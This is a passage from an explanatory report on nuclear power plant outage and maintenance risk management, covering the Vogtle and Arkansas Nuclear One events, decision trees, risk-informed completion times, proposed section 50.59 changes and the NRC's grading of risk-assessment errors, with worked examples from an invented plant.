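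According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-25* (1990), a preliminary account, the remaining diesel started but shut down automatically after 80 seconds. Operators restarted it about 18 minutes after the first start, but it stopped after 70 seconds. At 9:56 they started it in an emergency mode that bypasses most of its protective trips, and it kept running. By then the cooling water had warmed from 90 to 136°F (32 to 58°C), according to the control-room instruments.

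At that rate, the water would have boiled about an hour later, at roughly 10:55. The crew did not finish closing the containment until 11:03, though they might have hurried if the diesel had failed a third time. The timing of the accident also helped, because the decay heat was fairly low four weeks after shutdown. With the boiling times typical of the 1999 outages, which reached mid-loop about four days after shutdown, the water would have boiled before the diesel was running properly.

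Unit 1 had grid power throughout, on circuits that served its ordinary equipment. The plant had no procedure for connecting those circuits to the safety equipment, and no regulation required one.

The NRC's full investigation, *Loss of Vital AC Power and the Residual Heat Removal System*, followed in June 1990. One finding concerned the control of work in the switchyard, and the NRC later told plants about two similar events elsewhere. Vogtle also prompted a broader NRC study, *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993). The NRC concluded that plants had protected the public adequately during shutdown, but it traced most of the weaknesses it found to "the false premise that 'shutdown' means 'safe.'"

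While that study was under way, the industry wrote its own guidance. The Nuclear Management and Resources Council, a trade body that later became part of NEI, issued NUMARC 91-06, *Guidelines for Industry Actions to Assess Shutdown Management*, in December 1991. All 13 sites in the 1999 review used it to plan their outages. In a notice, the NRC (1994) credited better outage programmes with reducing shutdown risk at many plants, although it found the improvement uneven.

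### From safety functions to colours

NUMARC 91-06 organises the assessment around five key safety functions, which NEI carried over into its Maintenance Rule guide:

- removing decay heat;
- keeping enough water in the reactor (inventory control);
- supplying electrical power;
- preventing the nuclear chain reaction from restarting (reactivity control);
- keeping the containment closed, or being able to close it in time.

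For each function, analysts draw a decision tree that branches first on the state of the plant and then on how much equipment is available. Weglian says the path through the tree often depends on the number of trains that can perform the function. The software can use fault-tree logic to identify these trains, excluding any disabled by a missing support system, without calculating a probability. Engineers call this a defence-in-depth assessment because it measures how many layers of protection remain.

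For example, a hypothetical tree for electrical power branches first on whether the cavity is flooded or the reactor is at mid-loop, and then on how many grid connections and emergency diesels can supply the safety equipment.

| Power sources available | Cavity flooded | Mid-loop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Green | Green |
| 3 | Green | Yellow |
| 2 | Yellow | Orange |
| 1 | Orange | Red |

Vogtle had only one transformer and one diesel generator available at mid-loop, so its rating on this tree would have been orange even before the truck accident. That rating would have given planners a reason to finish work on the other transformer or diesel before going to mid-loop, or to keep vehicles out of the switchyard.

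NEI points out that work can threaten a safety function without taking anything out of service, so for some jobs it is not enough to count the available trains. Moving one valve may leave the plant a single failure away from draining the reactor, and operating one switchyard breaker may put grid power at similar risk. A tree whose only input is a list of unavailable equipment will not account for either action unless someone adds it.

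### Running the schedule and moving jobs

Outage planners give the software a schedule with the start and finish of each job, the equipment it disables and the expected water level. The software steps through the schedule, reassesses the plant whenever something changes, and draws a coloured band for each safety function. If the plant has a shutdown PRA, it also plots a curve of the calculated risk. As with work at power, planners look for the peaks and try to separate the jobs that cause them.

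Suppose a draft schedule for a plant with two grid connections and two diesels has mid-loop on days 4 and 5, an overhaul of diesel B from day 3 to day 9, and work on one grid connection on day 5. Under the tree above, day 4 is yellow, with three power sources left, and day 5 is orange, with two. If crews unload the fuel by day 10, planners can move both jobs to after that date, which makes both mid-loop days green. The fuel will then need cooling in the spent fuel pool, so planners have to check that the moved jobs leave enough power for the pool's pumps and that the overhaul won't delay the return of the fuel.

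In the 1999 review, NRC analysts found that a site's risk staff generally did this work with the schedulers. Managers approved the resulting report, and control-room crews used it during the outage. Of 15 outages that used mid-loop or a similarly low water level, nine did so with a diesel out of service or significant switchyard work under way, and at least one with both. This was nine years after Vogtle, though by then the plants took more precautions, such as protected equipment, detailed briefings and, in some cases, temporary generators. One plant allowed no diesel or switchyard work at mid-loop and started many of its standby systems beforehand, so that they could not fail to start when needed.

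Most plants went to mid-loop early, while decay heat was high, because steam generator inspections often determined the length of the outage. It isn't clear that this saved time. Plants that waited longer before mid-loop had slightly shorter outages (a correlation of −0.26), though with so few outages this could easily be chance.

### What published risk profiles show

The same review collected the calculated risk of each outage that had one. Its figures for pressurised water reactors are based on 12 data points for total risk. Its figures for boiling water reactors, which make steam in the reactor vessel, are based on only three outages, one of which ran long because of damaged fuel.

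| Calculated core damage probability | Pressurised water reactors | Boiling water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Whole outage, mean | 1.2e-4 | 8.6e-7 |
| Whole outage, range | 1.5e-6 to 6.6e-4 | 2.0e-8 to 1.7e-6 |
| Peak per hour, mean | 1.6e-6 | 1.2e-8 |
| Peak per hour, range | 2.0e-8 to 5.0e-6 | 3.3e-10 to 3.1e-8 |

The highest total for a pressurised water reactor is 440 times the lowest, although most of the outages were similar in kind and length. The NRC analysts attributed the spread to modelling assumptions and data rather than real differences in risk. The mean of 1.2e-4 is also doubtful, because it would make one outage as risky as 19 years of operation at the baseline of the invented plant with two diesels and a turbine-driven pump.

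At plants with their own shutdown models, the estimated peak core damage frequency at mid-loop is between 1e-4 and 5e-4 a year. The mean peak in the table, converted to a yearly rate, is 1.4e-2, at least 28 times higher. Using the top of the plant-specific range, the analysts estimated that a typical 22-hour period at mid-loop adds about 1.3e-6 to the core damage probability. That would be just above the level at which the industry guide recommends risk management actions for work at power.

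The shape of the risk curve was much more consistent than its height. In a typical pressurised water reactor, risk starts low, jumps when crews drain the steam generator tubes and can no longer use them for cooling, and peaks at mid-loop. It falls as the water level rises and the decay heat declines. Once all the fuel is in the pool, core damage in the reactor is impossible and the main concern is that the pool could boil. A second, lower peak follows refuelling, when crews drain to mid-loop again to restore the steam generators. Predicted and actual totals for the same plant also agreed closely. The calculations therefore seem good enough for choosing which week to overhaul a diesel generator, but not for comparing one plant's outage with another's.

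Japanese engineers have also built shutdown calculations into a risk monitor called COSMOS. *Risk Monitoring for Nuclear Power Plant Applications Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Kuramoto, 2014) reports that they use it both for maintenance at power and to evaluate the shutdown risk of every outage.

### Decision trees and quantified models

A quantified shutdown PRA needs far more input than a decision tree, which needs a list of safety functions, rules for how much equipment each one requires, and an accurate schedule. An outage passes through many plant states, each with its own water level, decay heat and equipment line-up, and analysts have to work out what can go wrong in each state and what would be enough to stop it. They also need probabilities for human actions, which matter more during an outage than at power because operators have to start much of the equipment by hand.

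The two methods can disagree because a tree usually leaves out how long a state lasts and how fast events would unfold. For example, the invented tree gives the same colour to two mid-loops with identical equipment, one on day 4 and one on day 25. If the chance of losing cooling is 1 in 10,000 each time, and operators fail to restore it in time once in 100 attempts on day 4 and once in 1,000 on day 25, the core damage probability is 1e-6 on day 4 and 1e-7 on day 25. Analysts can add a question about time to boiling to the tree, but each new question multiplies the branches they have to draw and justify.

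A tree can also be stricter than the calculation. With the cavity flooded and days available for repairs, losing one of three power sources may hardly change the calculated risk, but it turns the tree from green to yellow. Some planners may prefer the stricter result because the calculation depends on repairs that nobody has rehearsed.

Of the 13 sites in the 1999 review, two used only qualitative methods, eight used a commercial product with generic models adjusted for the plant, and three had their own shutdown models. NEI's 2015 guide still describes shutdown assessment as generally qualitative. Cost is presumably one reason, and the wide spread in calculated results is another. Agreement on methods also came slowly. In a staff paper, the NRC (2000) reported continuing concerns about the methods available for shutdown risk. Wakefield (2018), in *2018 Status of "Requirements for Low Power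 and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment"*, reported that a standard had been in development for more than a decade. It was to cover qualitative assessments as well as PRAs, so its drafters evidently expected qualitative methods to remain in use.

### The dropped stator at Arkansas Nuclear One

On 31 March 2013, contractors at Arkansas Nuclear One were moving the stator, the 525-ton stationary part of unit 1's main generator, when their temporary crane collapsed. The accident killed one worker and injured eight. The stator hit the turbine deck and fell more than 30 feet into a loading bay, cutting off unit 1's grid power and breaking a fire main.

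Unit 1 was refuelling, with fuel in the open reactor and more than 23 feet of water above the vessel's rim. Both emergency diesels started, and operators restored the first cooling train within six minutes and the second within 16. The water hardly warmed. The NRC later estimated that, without cooling, the water would have taken 11 hours to boil and four days to uncover the fuel. Unit 1 relied on its diesels for power for about six days.

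#### What the assessment covered and missed

The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2013) describes how the plant had assessed the lift. Its shutdown safety procedure was meant to satisfy paragraph (a)(4), and a team had reviewed the outage schedule. In January, the team asked whether three activities needed contingency plans, including "flying the stator on the turbine deck". Outage managers decided that the stator lift did not need one, because they thought a problem very unlikely and relied on the large volume of water above the fuel. The only practical measure was a temporary power supply for a pump that helped cool the spent fuel pool. Crews had prepared it but had not installed it when the lift began.

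The assessment missed that every available grid connection for unit 1 ran beneath the stator's path. One of the unit's two main supply buses was already out of service, so both safety trains were drawing grid power through the other. The briefing for the lift covered industrial safety but set no conditions on the state of the reactor or its power supplies.

In the invented tree, unit 1 was green because it had three power sources (one grid connection and two diesels) and a flooded cavity. The lift took nothing out of service, so it would not have changed the count. But the plant's own checklist for heavy loads suggested the option of assuming that a dropped load disables whatever is underneath, which would have left two sources, or yellow. The schedule also had crews positioning the replacement stator while one diesel and one battery were out of service. With the same assumption, that would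 have left one source, or orange. A simple tree could therefore have shown the danger if someone had entered the possible drop.

Counting two diesels as available was also too generous, because the second depended on the first. The battery for the second safety train was disconnected, and the charger used in its place drew power from the first train. If the first diesel had failed, the second would not have started normally. The second actually started about ten seconds late, after the first had restored power to the charger. The two air compressors that kept temporary seals inflated in the reactor's pipes had a similar weakness. On paper they were a primary and a backup supply, with different power sources, but the stator cut off power to both. The plant had kept nitrogen bottles as a backup until 2010, but stopped because carrying them in was inconvenient. The seals leaked only a little.

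Unit 2, next door, was at full power. Its operators had judged that the lift was unlikely to affect the unit because none of its equipment was directly under the load. The impact shook a relay and tripped a coolant pump, which shut the reactor down. Ninety-three minutes later, water from the broken fire main shorted out one of the unit's grid supplies.

#### How the NRC rated the event

The 2013 inspectors left open whether the plant had managed its shutdown risk properly. The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2014) closed that question without a finding. The plant's procedure classed the lift as high impact but low probability, a combination that required no contingency plan. The inspectors judged this consistent with the industry's Maintenance Rule guide. The violation they found concerned the crane. The plant had not adequately checked the contractor's design calculation or made sure that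 anyone load-tested the crane.

The NRC rates findings green, white, yellow or red in rising order of significance, on a scale separate from a plant's own risk colours. Its analysts had no shutdown model of unit 1, so they adapted their model of the plant at power. They treated the loss of grid power as certain and calculated a core damage probability of 3.8e-4, which made the finding a preliminary red. Nearly all of that probability came from cases where both diesels failed and were not repaired. With the second diesel in maintenance, the probability rose ninefold to 3.5e-3. That maintenance was about to begin, and the plant had no rule delaying it until the lifts were over.

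The plant objected that its staff could have reconnected power before the fuel was uncovered. It estimated a 97% chance of success and a core damage probability of 4.8e-6, which would make the finding white. The NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2014) explains that the agency accepted that the fuel would have taken longer to be uncovered, which lowered its figure to 2.6e-4. The agency then allowed only a 90% chance of reconnecting power, because the crew would have been working under stress in a dark, flooded plant. The final estimate was 6e-5, or yellow. The finding for Unit 2 was also yellow, at 2.8e-5, against the plant's estimate of 1.8e-6. In January 2015 the NRC issued another yellow finding to both units, over flood barriers.

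If a drop carries a core damage probability of 6e-5, the final figure for unit 1, the lift stays below the industry guide's 1e-6 threshold as long as the chance of a drop is less than 1 in 60. On the preliminary model the limit is about 1 in 380, and with a diesel in maintenance it is 1 in 3,500. Managers could reasonably have expected a properly designed and tested crane to meet the first limit, and perhaps the second. But the part of the crane that failed had never carried a load as heavy as the stator, and its designers had relied partly on a wrong assumption.

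## Repair deadlines set by a live risk calculation

When a reactor is at power, any breakdown in its safety equipment starts the completion time, the period its technical specifications allow for repair. Many American plants may now extend this period by calculating how much risk the unavailable equipment adds. The plant works out this risk-informed completion time (RICT) for its actual configuration, up to 30 days.

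### The two formulas

In an example from the NRC's model evaluation of these programmes, a plant with one subsystem of a safety system inoperable has seven days to restore it, or longer if its RICT programme allows. If it misses the deadline, it must shut the reactor down within six hours and have it cold within 36. Engineers call the original seven days the front stop and the 30-day maximum the back stop.

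Between the two, the deadline depends on the ICDP (the rise in CDF multiplied by the time elapsed). Staff must take risk management actions once the ICDP passes 1e-6, and finish the repair before it reaches 1e-5. Dividing each limit by the rise in CDF gives the time available:

- time to required action = 1e-6 ÷ rise in CDF;
- RICT = 1e-5 ÷ rise in CDF, or 30 days if that is shorter.

The rise in CDF is a yearly rate, so the results are in years. Both limits match the thresholds recommended in the industry's Maintenance Rule guide, but a plant with a RICT programme has them written into its licence.

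A second pair of limits, ten times smaller, applies to large early releases, and the plant must use whichever deadline comes first. The release limit takes over when more than a tenth of the added core damage would lead to a large early release. (An appendix to the NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), a procedure for its inspectors, gives 1e-6 as the threshold for both the required actions and the RICT. This is probably a slip.)

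For the invented plant with two diesels and a turbine-driven pump, planned work on diesel A raises the CDF by 2.94e-5 a year. Dividing 1e-6 by this gives 0.034 years, or 12.4 days.

| Configuration | Rise in CDF per year | Action required after | 1e-5 ÷ rise in CDF | RICT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel A in planned maintenance | 2.9e-5 | 12.4 days | 124 days | 30 days |
| Diesel A failed, cause unknown | 6.5e-5 | 5.7 days | 57 days | 30 days |
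| Diesel A in planned maintenance, pump also out | 6.1e-4 | 14 hours | 5.9 days | 5.9 days |
| Diesel A failed, cause unknown, pump also out | 1.3e-3 | 6.7 hours | 2.8 days | 2.8 days |

Staff sometimes have to act before the time in the third column. If they plan a 20-day overhaul of diesel A, they know it will pass the 12-day mark, so they must start the precautions at the earliest appropriate time.

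The choice of baseline affects these times. NRC inspectors check that a plant has removed average maintenance from its model, because leaving it in would make the rise in CDF too small. The rise is too small if only the baseline includes average maintenance. If the configuration's CDF includes it too, the rise with diesel A out is almost twice as large, as in the earlier ICDP example, and action is due after 6.9 days.

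### How much the calculation decides

The 30-day maximum applies whenever the rise in CDF is below about 1.2e-4 a year. At the invented plant, this includes an outage of either machine alone. The programme also bars plants from voluntarily entering a configuration with a CDF above 1e-3 a year. In the Maintenance Rule guide, that limit is only advice. A planned configuration just below it would have a RICT of 3.7 days at the invented plant. Calculated deadlines for planned work therefore fall between 3.7 and 30 days, and many ordinary outages will get the full 30.

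The 30-day maximum makes the deadline less sensitive to errors in the model than the formula suggests. For diesel A, if the pump's failure probability is three times higher than the model assumes, the rise in CDF triples too, and action is due after 4.1 days instead of 12.4. But the RICT would still be 30 days, since the formula would give 41. Subtracting the baseline does not cancel this error, though the NRC argues that most uncertainties have little effect on this kind of decision because they affect the baseline and the changed configuration in a similar way.

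The calculation can lengthen a deadline but not shorten it. If the front stop for diesel A were seven days, the plant would still have all seven days with the pump out, even though the RICT would be only 5.9 days. RICTs therefore don't fix the weakness that Samanta and colleagues described in 1992, that two components in different systems can both be out within their own limits. Plants have to catch such combinations through the Maintenance Rule assessment.

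### When something else breaks during the repair

A risk-informed completion time (RICT) changes with the plant's configuration. Suppose diesel A has been out for ten days of planned work when the turbine-driven pump fails. The plant has already accumulated an incremental core damage probability (ICDP) of 8.1e-7, which leaves 9.2e-6 before it reaches the limit. With both machines out, the plant will reach the limit in another 5.5 days, so the deadline for diesel A moves from day 30 to about day 15.

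The ICDP reaches 1e-6 much sooner, less than three hours after the pump fails, but staff may have up to 12 hours to recalculate. If they used all 12, the ICDP would have reached 1.6e-6 and the precautions would be about nine hours late. In practice, operators who have just lost a second important machine will probably start protecting the third without waiting for a calculation.

If the crew fixes the pump two days later, the diesel's deadline returns to day 30. Staff do not have to recalculate the RICT after a change that lowers the risk, so they can keep working to the shorter deadline. If a new calculation shows that the deadline has already passed, the plant must begin shutting down.

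### When a breakdown may have a shared cause

If staff have not ruled out a shared cause by the front stop, they must either allow for it in the calculation or take extra precautions, which must also make the initiating event less likely where practicable. With only diesel A out, the RICT is 30 days either way. Allowing for a shared cause cuts the calculated limit from 124 days to 57 and brings the required precautions forward from 12.4 days to 5.7.

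The choice matters more if someone then wants to take the pump out for maintenance. Including the possible shared cause gives a CDF of 1.3e-3 a year, which is above the ceiling for voluntary entry, so the plant could not start the job. If the plant had chosen extra precautions instead, its calculated CDF would be 6.2e-4, below the ceiling, and it could start. The real chance that diesel B has the same fault is the same either way. The precautions may reduce the risk in other ways, and sensible managers would leave the pump in service, but a plant that relied on the calculated CDF could justify removing it.

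### Loss of a whole safety function

Under the NRC's template, a plant cannot use a RICT when a system can no longer perform its function, even if the risk calculation would allow time for repairs. With both diesels out, the formula would allow the invented plant 2.4 days, but the plant must instead follow the fixed requirements in its technical specifications, which may mean shutting down. The rule limits how far a plant can rely on its PRA, because a model that underestimates how often the grid fails would make the loss of both diesels look tolerable.

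The rule applies to each system separately. With diesel A and the turbine-driven pump both out of service, diesel B can still power electric pumps, so no system has completely lost its function and the RICT of 5.9 days is available. But after a loss of grid power, one more failure would damage the core.

A plant may seek permission to use a RICT with both of its grid connections out, because the safety analysis already assumes that the grid can fail and relies on the diesels. The NRC's reviewers then have to confirm that the diesels alone can supply the necessary power. The inspection procedure also covers plants whose licences permit a RICT after a loss of function, under additional constraints.

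The deadline can also depend on whether staff judge inoperable equipment to be available. Suppose the specifications require diesel A to start within ten seconds and it takes 12. Analysts may be able to show that 12 seconds is soon enough for the accidents in the PRA. If they then count the diesel as fully functional, the calculated CDF does not rise and the plant gets the full 30 days. This is reasonable if the analysis is sound. The NRC tells its inspectors to check that the plant has documented credible reasons.

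### Adding up the year's risk

Each RICT has its own limit, so a plant could use one after another. To prevent this, the programme requires plants to add up the risk from all time spent beyond front stops. The inspection procedure sets the period for this total at 52 weeks. The total must stay below 1e-5 a year for core damage and 1e-6 for large early releases, and the plant's overall CDF must be below 1e-4.

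Suppose the invented plant has a three-day front stop for diesel A and uses the full 30 days. The 27 extra days add 2.2e-6. The plant could do this at most four times in a year without exceeding the limit, for a total of 8.7e-6. Diesel A would then be out for 120 days of the year, and the plant's average CDF would be about two and a half times its baseline. The plant would probably have to act before then, because the Maintenance Rule's performance criteria also cover how long equipment is unavailable.

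The yearly total leaves out the risk added before each front stop. If the plant took diesel A out for three days every month, as in the earlier example of repeated outages, this would add 2.9e-6 to the year's risk, and none of it would count towards the total. The limit therefore applies only to the risk added by the RICT programme, not to all the risk from maintenance.

### Hazards and new methods in the model

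A plant's RICT calculation must include fires and floods inside the plant and account for earthquakes and other outside hazards. A plant without an earthquake PRA may use a cautious fixed allowance. If the invented plant had to add 1e-5 a year to every rise in CDF for earthquakes, planned work on diesel A would require action after 9.3 days instead of 12.4.

Under the 2018 template, plants needed permission before using any PRA method that the NRC had not approved for the programme or for general use. A later proposal, TSTF-591, lets them use a newly developed method without that permission if it has passed peer review and they report it before first use. Under the NRC's *Draft Model Safety Evaluation*, the report must identify the changed models, explain why the method is acceptable and list any changes to key assumptions. It must also explain how the plant has dealt with open findings about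 its own use of the method.

Even with this relaxation, a plant would need advance approval to replace its fixed earthquake allowance with an earthquake PRA, because its specifications would list the hazards that its RICT calculation must cover and how the plant assesses each one.

### From the first guide to a standard template

Plants had used PRAs to justify longer fixed completion times since the 1980s. EPRI's *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2003) lists Millstone, Palo Verde and the South Texas Project among the early cases. After a meeting with the industry in 1998, the NRC recommended a wider effort to base technical specifications on risk. By 2003 the industry was sponsoring eight initiatives, including one for flexible completion times, labeled 4B.

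EPRI reasoned that plants already had to assess each configuration under the Maintenance Rule, so the same assessment could set the repair deadline. It proposed four additions: a prompt response to unplanned high-risk conditions, an assessment of common-cause failure after a breakdown, a formal process for deciding whether to shut down, and a way of dealing with fires and external hazards. EPRI expected flexible deadlines to reduce risk, because plants could do the most important repairs first and avoid unnecessary shutdowns. These were predictions by a utility-funded body, but the point about shutdowns is sound, since a shutdown may rely on the broken equipment.

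The company that runs South Texas gave technical support to EPRI's work. In November 2006, NEI completed its own guide, NEI 06-09, which became the basis of the RICT method. The NRC accepted the guide in May 2007, with limitations and conditions. South Texas appears to have been the first plant to receive approval, also in 2007.

Those limitations later caused trouble because the "approved" version of NEI's guide did not mark the passages that the NRC's conditions had changed. NEI issued this version, NEI 06-09-A, in October 2012 as a 93-page document that combined the NRC's evaluation with the 2006 text. Leaving the changes unmarked was normal practice at the time, but readers had to work out for themselves which parts of the guide still applied.

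Meanwhile, the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, had prepared a template for licence changes, TSTF-505, so that each plant would not have to write its own. In March 2012 the NRC announced that the template was available, but its reviewers found problems when plants applied to use it, and in November 2016 the NRC suspended its approval. Cusumano (2018), then chief of the NRC's technical specifications branch, explains in *Draft Revised Model Safety Evaluation for Traveler TSTF-505* that the template did not properly reflect the precautions and limitations on NEI 06-09-A.

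The revised template, dated July 2018, separates conditions that plants can adopt as standard from those that need justification at each plant. For the second group, a plant must confirm that the condition is not a loss of function and that its PRA models the condition properly. These additions suggest the reviewers had worried that, under the old template, a plant might apply a RICT to a system that could no longer do its job, or calculate one from a model that barely represented the equipment.

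By the end of September 2025, plants had applied to use RICTs at 71 reactor units and the NRC had approved 65, according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The NRC was still reviewing the other six. The approved units made up roughly two thirds of the country's fleet of about 95 operating reactors.

The NRC's figures count approvals, not extended repairs, and an approved plant need not extend any deadline. The figures therefore don't show whether plants use RICTs mainly for occasional breakdowns that take a long time to repair or routinely to schedule long overhauls at power. The added risk depends heavily on which use is more common. At the invented plant, one 30-day outage of diesel A in a year would add an ICDP of 2.4e-6, and four would add 9.7e-6.

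### Risk results and permanent changes

RICTs cover temporary outages. For permanent changes, a proposed NRC licensing package would let plants use PRA results under section 50.59. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the agency published the proposal on 16 July 2026 and set a comment deadline of 31 August.

Section 50.59 lets a plant change its equipment or procedures without permission unless the change meets one of several criteria. One criterion is a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, and another is such an increase in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction. When the NRC wrote the present version in 1999, it did not allow plants to use PRA results to judge these increases, though it recognised that this might become possible.

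Under the proposed section 50.59(e), a plant could show that an increase was minimal by calculating its effect on the CDF and the large early release frequency. The plant would have to maintain its safety margins and defence in depth, and its PRA would have to cover the change fully. The NRC would also have to have already accepted the model for another purpose, a condition that a plant with a RICT programme could probably meet. The other criteria would not change, and plants could still use engineering judgement if they preferred.

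*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the numerical limits. A change must add less than 5e-7 a year to the CDF and less than 5e-8 to the large early release frequency. The cumulative figures must stay below 1e-4 and 1e-5.

Suppose the operator of the invented plant wanted to replace a part of its turbine-driven pump with a cheaper one that raised the pump's failure probability from 5% to 6.8%. That is a rise of more than a third, which an engineer might well call more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. But the baseline CDF would rise by only 4.9e-7 a year, just inside the limit.

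The NRC supports the proposal because it considers plant risk the better test. It argues that a PRA covers the whole plant and can reveal weaknesses that a deterministic analysis misses. Plant staff and regulators could then focus on the changes that matter most for safety and decide more consistently which ones need review. The NRC also notes that it already uses risk results in other programmes, including the Maintenance Rule and fire protection.

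The pump example also shows a weakness in that argument. With diesel A out, the same new part would add 1.1e-5 a year to the CDF, about 23 times its effect on the baseline, and would shorten the diesel's time to required action from 12.4 days to 9.1. A plant would miss this if it tested the change only against the baseline and not in its usual maintenance configurations. Small changes can also accumulate. If the limit of 1e-4 applies to a plant's total CDF, the invented plant could make 187 changes of the largest permitted size before reaching it.

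The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the proposal. It acknowledges concerns about the quality of PRAs, their uncertainty and the effect of updating them, but thinks decades of peer review have shown plants can manage these problems. It is more worried about defence in depth and safety margins. The draft guidance calls for plants to document and justify how they have maintained both, but offers few criteria for judging whether they have succeeded. NRC staff review these judgements when plants apply for licence changes based on risk, but under section 50.59(e) plants would make them on their own.

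Eleven state attorneys general want the NRC to withdraw the whole package, of which section 50.59 is a small part. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), they object that 45 days was too short to study it alongside three related proposals, and that the NRC refused every request for more time. In 2024 the agency allowed 120 days for a single proposed rule on advanced reactors. They also argue that letting companies depart from established standards could increase the danger, especially at smaller firms without a safety record, and they urge the NRC to keep its independent oversight and verification. Their argument for independent verification applies directly to section 50.59(e) at existing plants, but their argument about inexperienced firms has less force there because the NRC has already accepted those plants' models.

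A second proposed change to section 50.59 concerns safety analysis methods. Plants now generally need NRC approval to adopt a different method unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the method for that use. The proposal would let a plant make some of these changes without seeking approval for each one if the NRC had approved its programme for testing computer models and measuring their uncertainty. The advisers asked the NRC to state explicitly that "modeling and simulation" includes PRAs.

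The committee recommended that the NRC focus its early audits or inspections of plant changes based on risk results on how plants had judged safety margins and defence in depth, and revise the guidance if necessary. The NRC could catch a poor judgement this way, but only after the plant had approved its own change.

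## How the regulator checks plants' risk assessments

Plant staff calculate the risk of each configuration, and the NRC checks a sample of their work. Inspectors compare these assessments with what they find in the plant. When an assessment is wrong or missing, the agency grades the error by how much risk the staff failed to count. NRC analysts can also repeat the calculation with the agency's own model of the plant, which does not depend on the plant's software.

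### What inspectors check

The current version of the NRC's procedure for these inspections, 71111.13, took effect on 1 September 2026. Each sample covers how the plant assessed and managed the risk of some planned or unplanned work. The table compares the yearly figures with those the NRC set in November 2000, when paragraph (a)(4) of the Maintenance Rule took effect.

| Site | Samples, 2000 | Samples, 2026 | Hours, 2000 | Hours, 2026 |
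|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 18 to 22 | 10 to 20 | 108 | 65 to 115 |
| Two reactors | 22 to 26 | 12 to 22 | 120 | 75 to 125 |
| Three reactors | 30 to 34 | 14 to 24 | 144 | 85 to 135 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | – | 7 to 9 | – | 35 to 45 |

The lower figure in each 2026 range is the minimum. Ten samples cover a small part of a year's maintenance. If one in ten of a plant's assessments were wrong, ten samples picked at random would miss all the wrong ones about 35% of the time, and twenty would miss them about 12% of the time. But inspectors favour higher-risk configurations, so they are more likely to catch an error in one of those than in a routine one.

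For each sample, inspectors check that staff assessed the risk before the work, or promptly after a breakdown, and that the assessment included everything out of service. They also check that staff used the risk monitor within its limits, put the plant in the right risk band, and kept the required precautions in place for the whole job. Under the industry guide, the plant does not have to do a late assessment if the crew has already restored the equipment, but the NRC may still need one to grade the seriousness of the error.

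Inspectors also walk through the work area. They may find that a crew has opened a flood barrier, blocked a sprinkler or run a temporary system that could flood a room. A risk monitor accounts for these changes only if someone enters them.

At plants that calculate their own repair deadlines, inspectors give priority to calculations that use newly developed PRA methods or changed assumptions. This partly makes up for the proposal to let plants adopt such methods without advance approval. Inspectors may skip a calculation whose result is less than a tenth of the threshold for action. That margin would cover most errors in a failure probability, but not every failure to record equipment that is out of service. At the invented plant with two diesels and a turbine-driven pump, staff who recorded that diesel A was out but forgot that the pump was too would understate the rise in CDF by a factor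 of 21.

### Turning an error into a graded finding

The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), usually called Appendix K, sets out how to grade these errors. The new version took effect on 18 May 2026. It uses the risk deficit, which is the actual incremental core damage probability (ICDP) minus the ICDP the plant calculated.

If the plant did no assessment, the deficit is the whole ICDP. If the actual ICDP is 1e-5 or more, the NRC subtracts 1e-6 from the deficit, because it does not normally expect plants to take special precautions when the ICDP is below 1e-6.

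The NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2020) graded every deficit below 1e-6 as green. The new version adds a "minor" category for errors that are not inspection findings.

| Risk deficit | Grade under the 2020 version | Grade since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1e-7 | Green | Minor |
| 1e-7 to 1e-6 | Green | Green |
| 1e-6 to 1e-5 | White | White |
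| 1e-5 to 1e-4 | Yellow | Yellow |
| Above 1e-4 | Red | Red |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. The NRC's *Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3* (2025), a letter about diesel generator relays, describes a white finding as one of low to moderate safety significance that may require additional inspections.

Precautions can lower the grade even though nobody can calculate their benefit precisely. Appendix K groups them into categories, such as making staff more aware of the risk, shortening the job, and limiting the size of the risk increase. A plant that took precautions in one or two categories gets credit for half an order of magnitude, and a plant that took them in three or more gets a full order. The flowchart gives more credit than this rule does. Half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3.2, would reduce a deficit of 4e-6 to 1.3e-6, which is still white,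 but the flowchart rates any deficit below 5e-6 green if the plant took precautions in one or two categories.

### Two worked examples

Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, received two green findings in the inspection areas of flooding and maintenance risk assessment in the first quarter of 2013, according to the NRC's *Inspection Report 05000346/2013002* (2013). The NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026) uses invented cases to show the arithmetic.

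In one example, a plant takes a diesel generator, a heat exchanger and a circuit breaker out of service for a planned 100 hours. Its risk assessment omits work on switchyard breakers and on a battery in the other safety train. Contractors are also using cranes near the switchyard, and the job overruns by 18 hours.

| | Plant's assessment | NRC's recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in CDF per year | 8.76e-4 | 6.09e-3 |
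| Duration | 100 hours | 118 hours |
| ICDP | 1.0e-5 | 8.2e-5 |

The deficit is 8.2e-5 − 1.0e-5 − 1e-6, or 7.1e-5. The plant's precautions were deficient in every category, so it gets no credit and the finding is yellow. Almost all the deficit came from the missing battery and the activity around the switchyard, where a truck had caused the real loss of power at Vogtle. At the plant's own estimate of the risk, the 18-hour overrun alone would have added only 1.8e-6, and the finding would have been green.

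In another case, staff leave a reactor cooling system out of the assessment while it is under maintenance for 12 days. The NRC puts the actual ICDP at 2.09e-6 and subtracts the plant's figure of 1e-6, which leaves a deficit of 1.09e-6 and results in a white finding. But the plant's figure seems wrong. The plant calculated a rise in CDF of 1.18e-5 a year, which gives an ICDP of 3.9e-7 over 12 days and would take a month to reach 1e-6. Using 12 days for both figures gives a deficit of 1.7e-6. The finding is still white, but the same error could change the colour of a result closer to a boundary.

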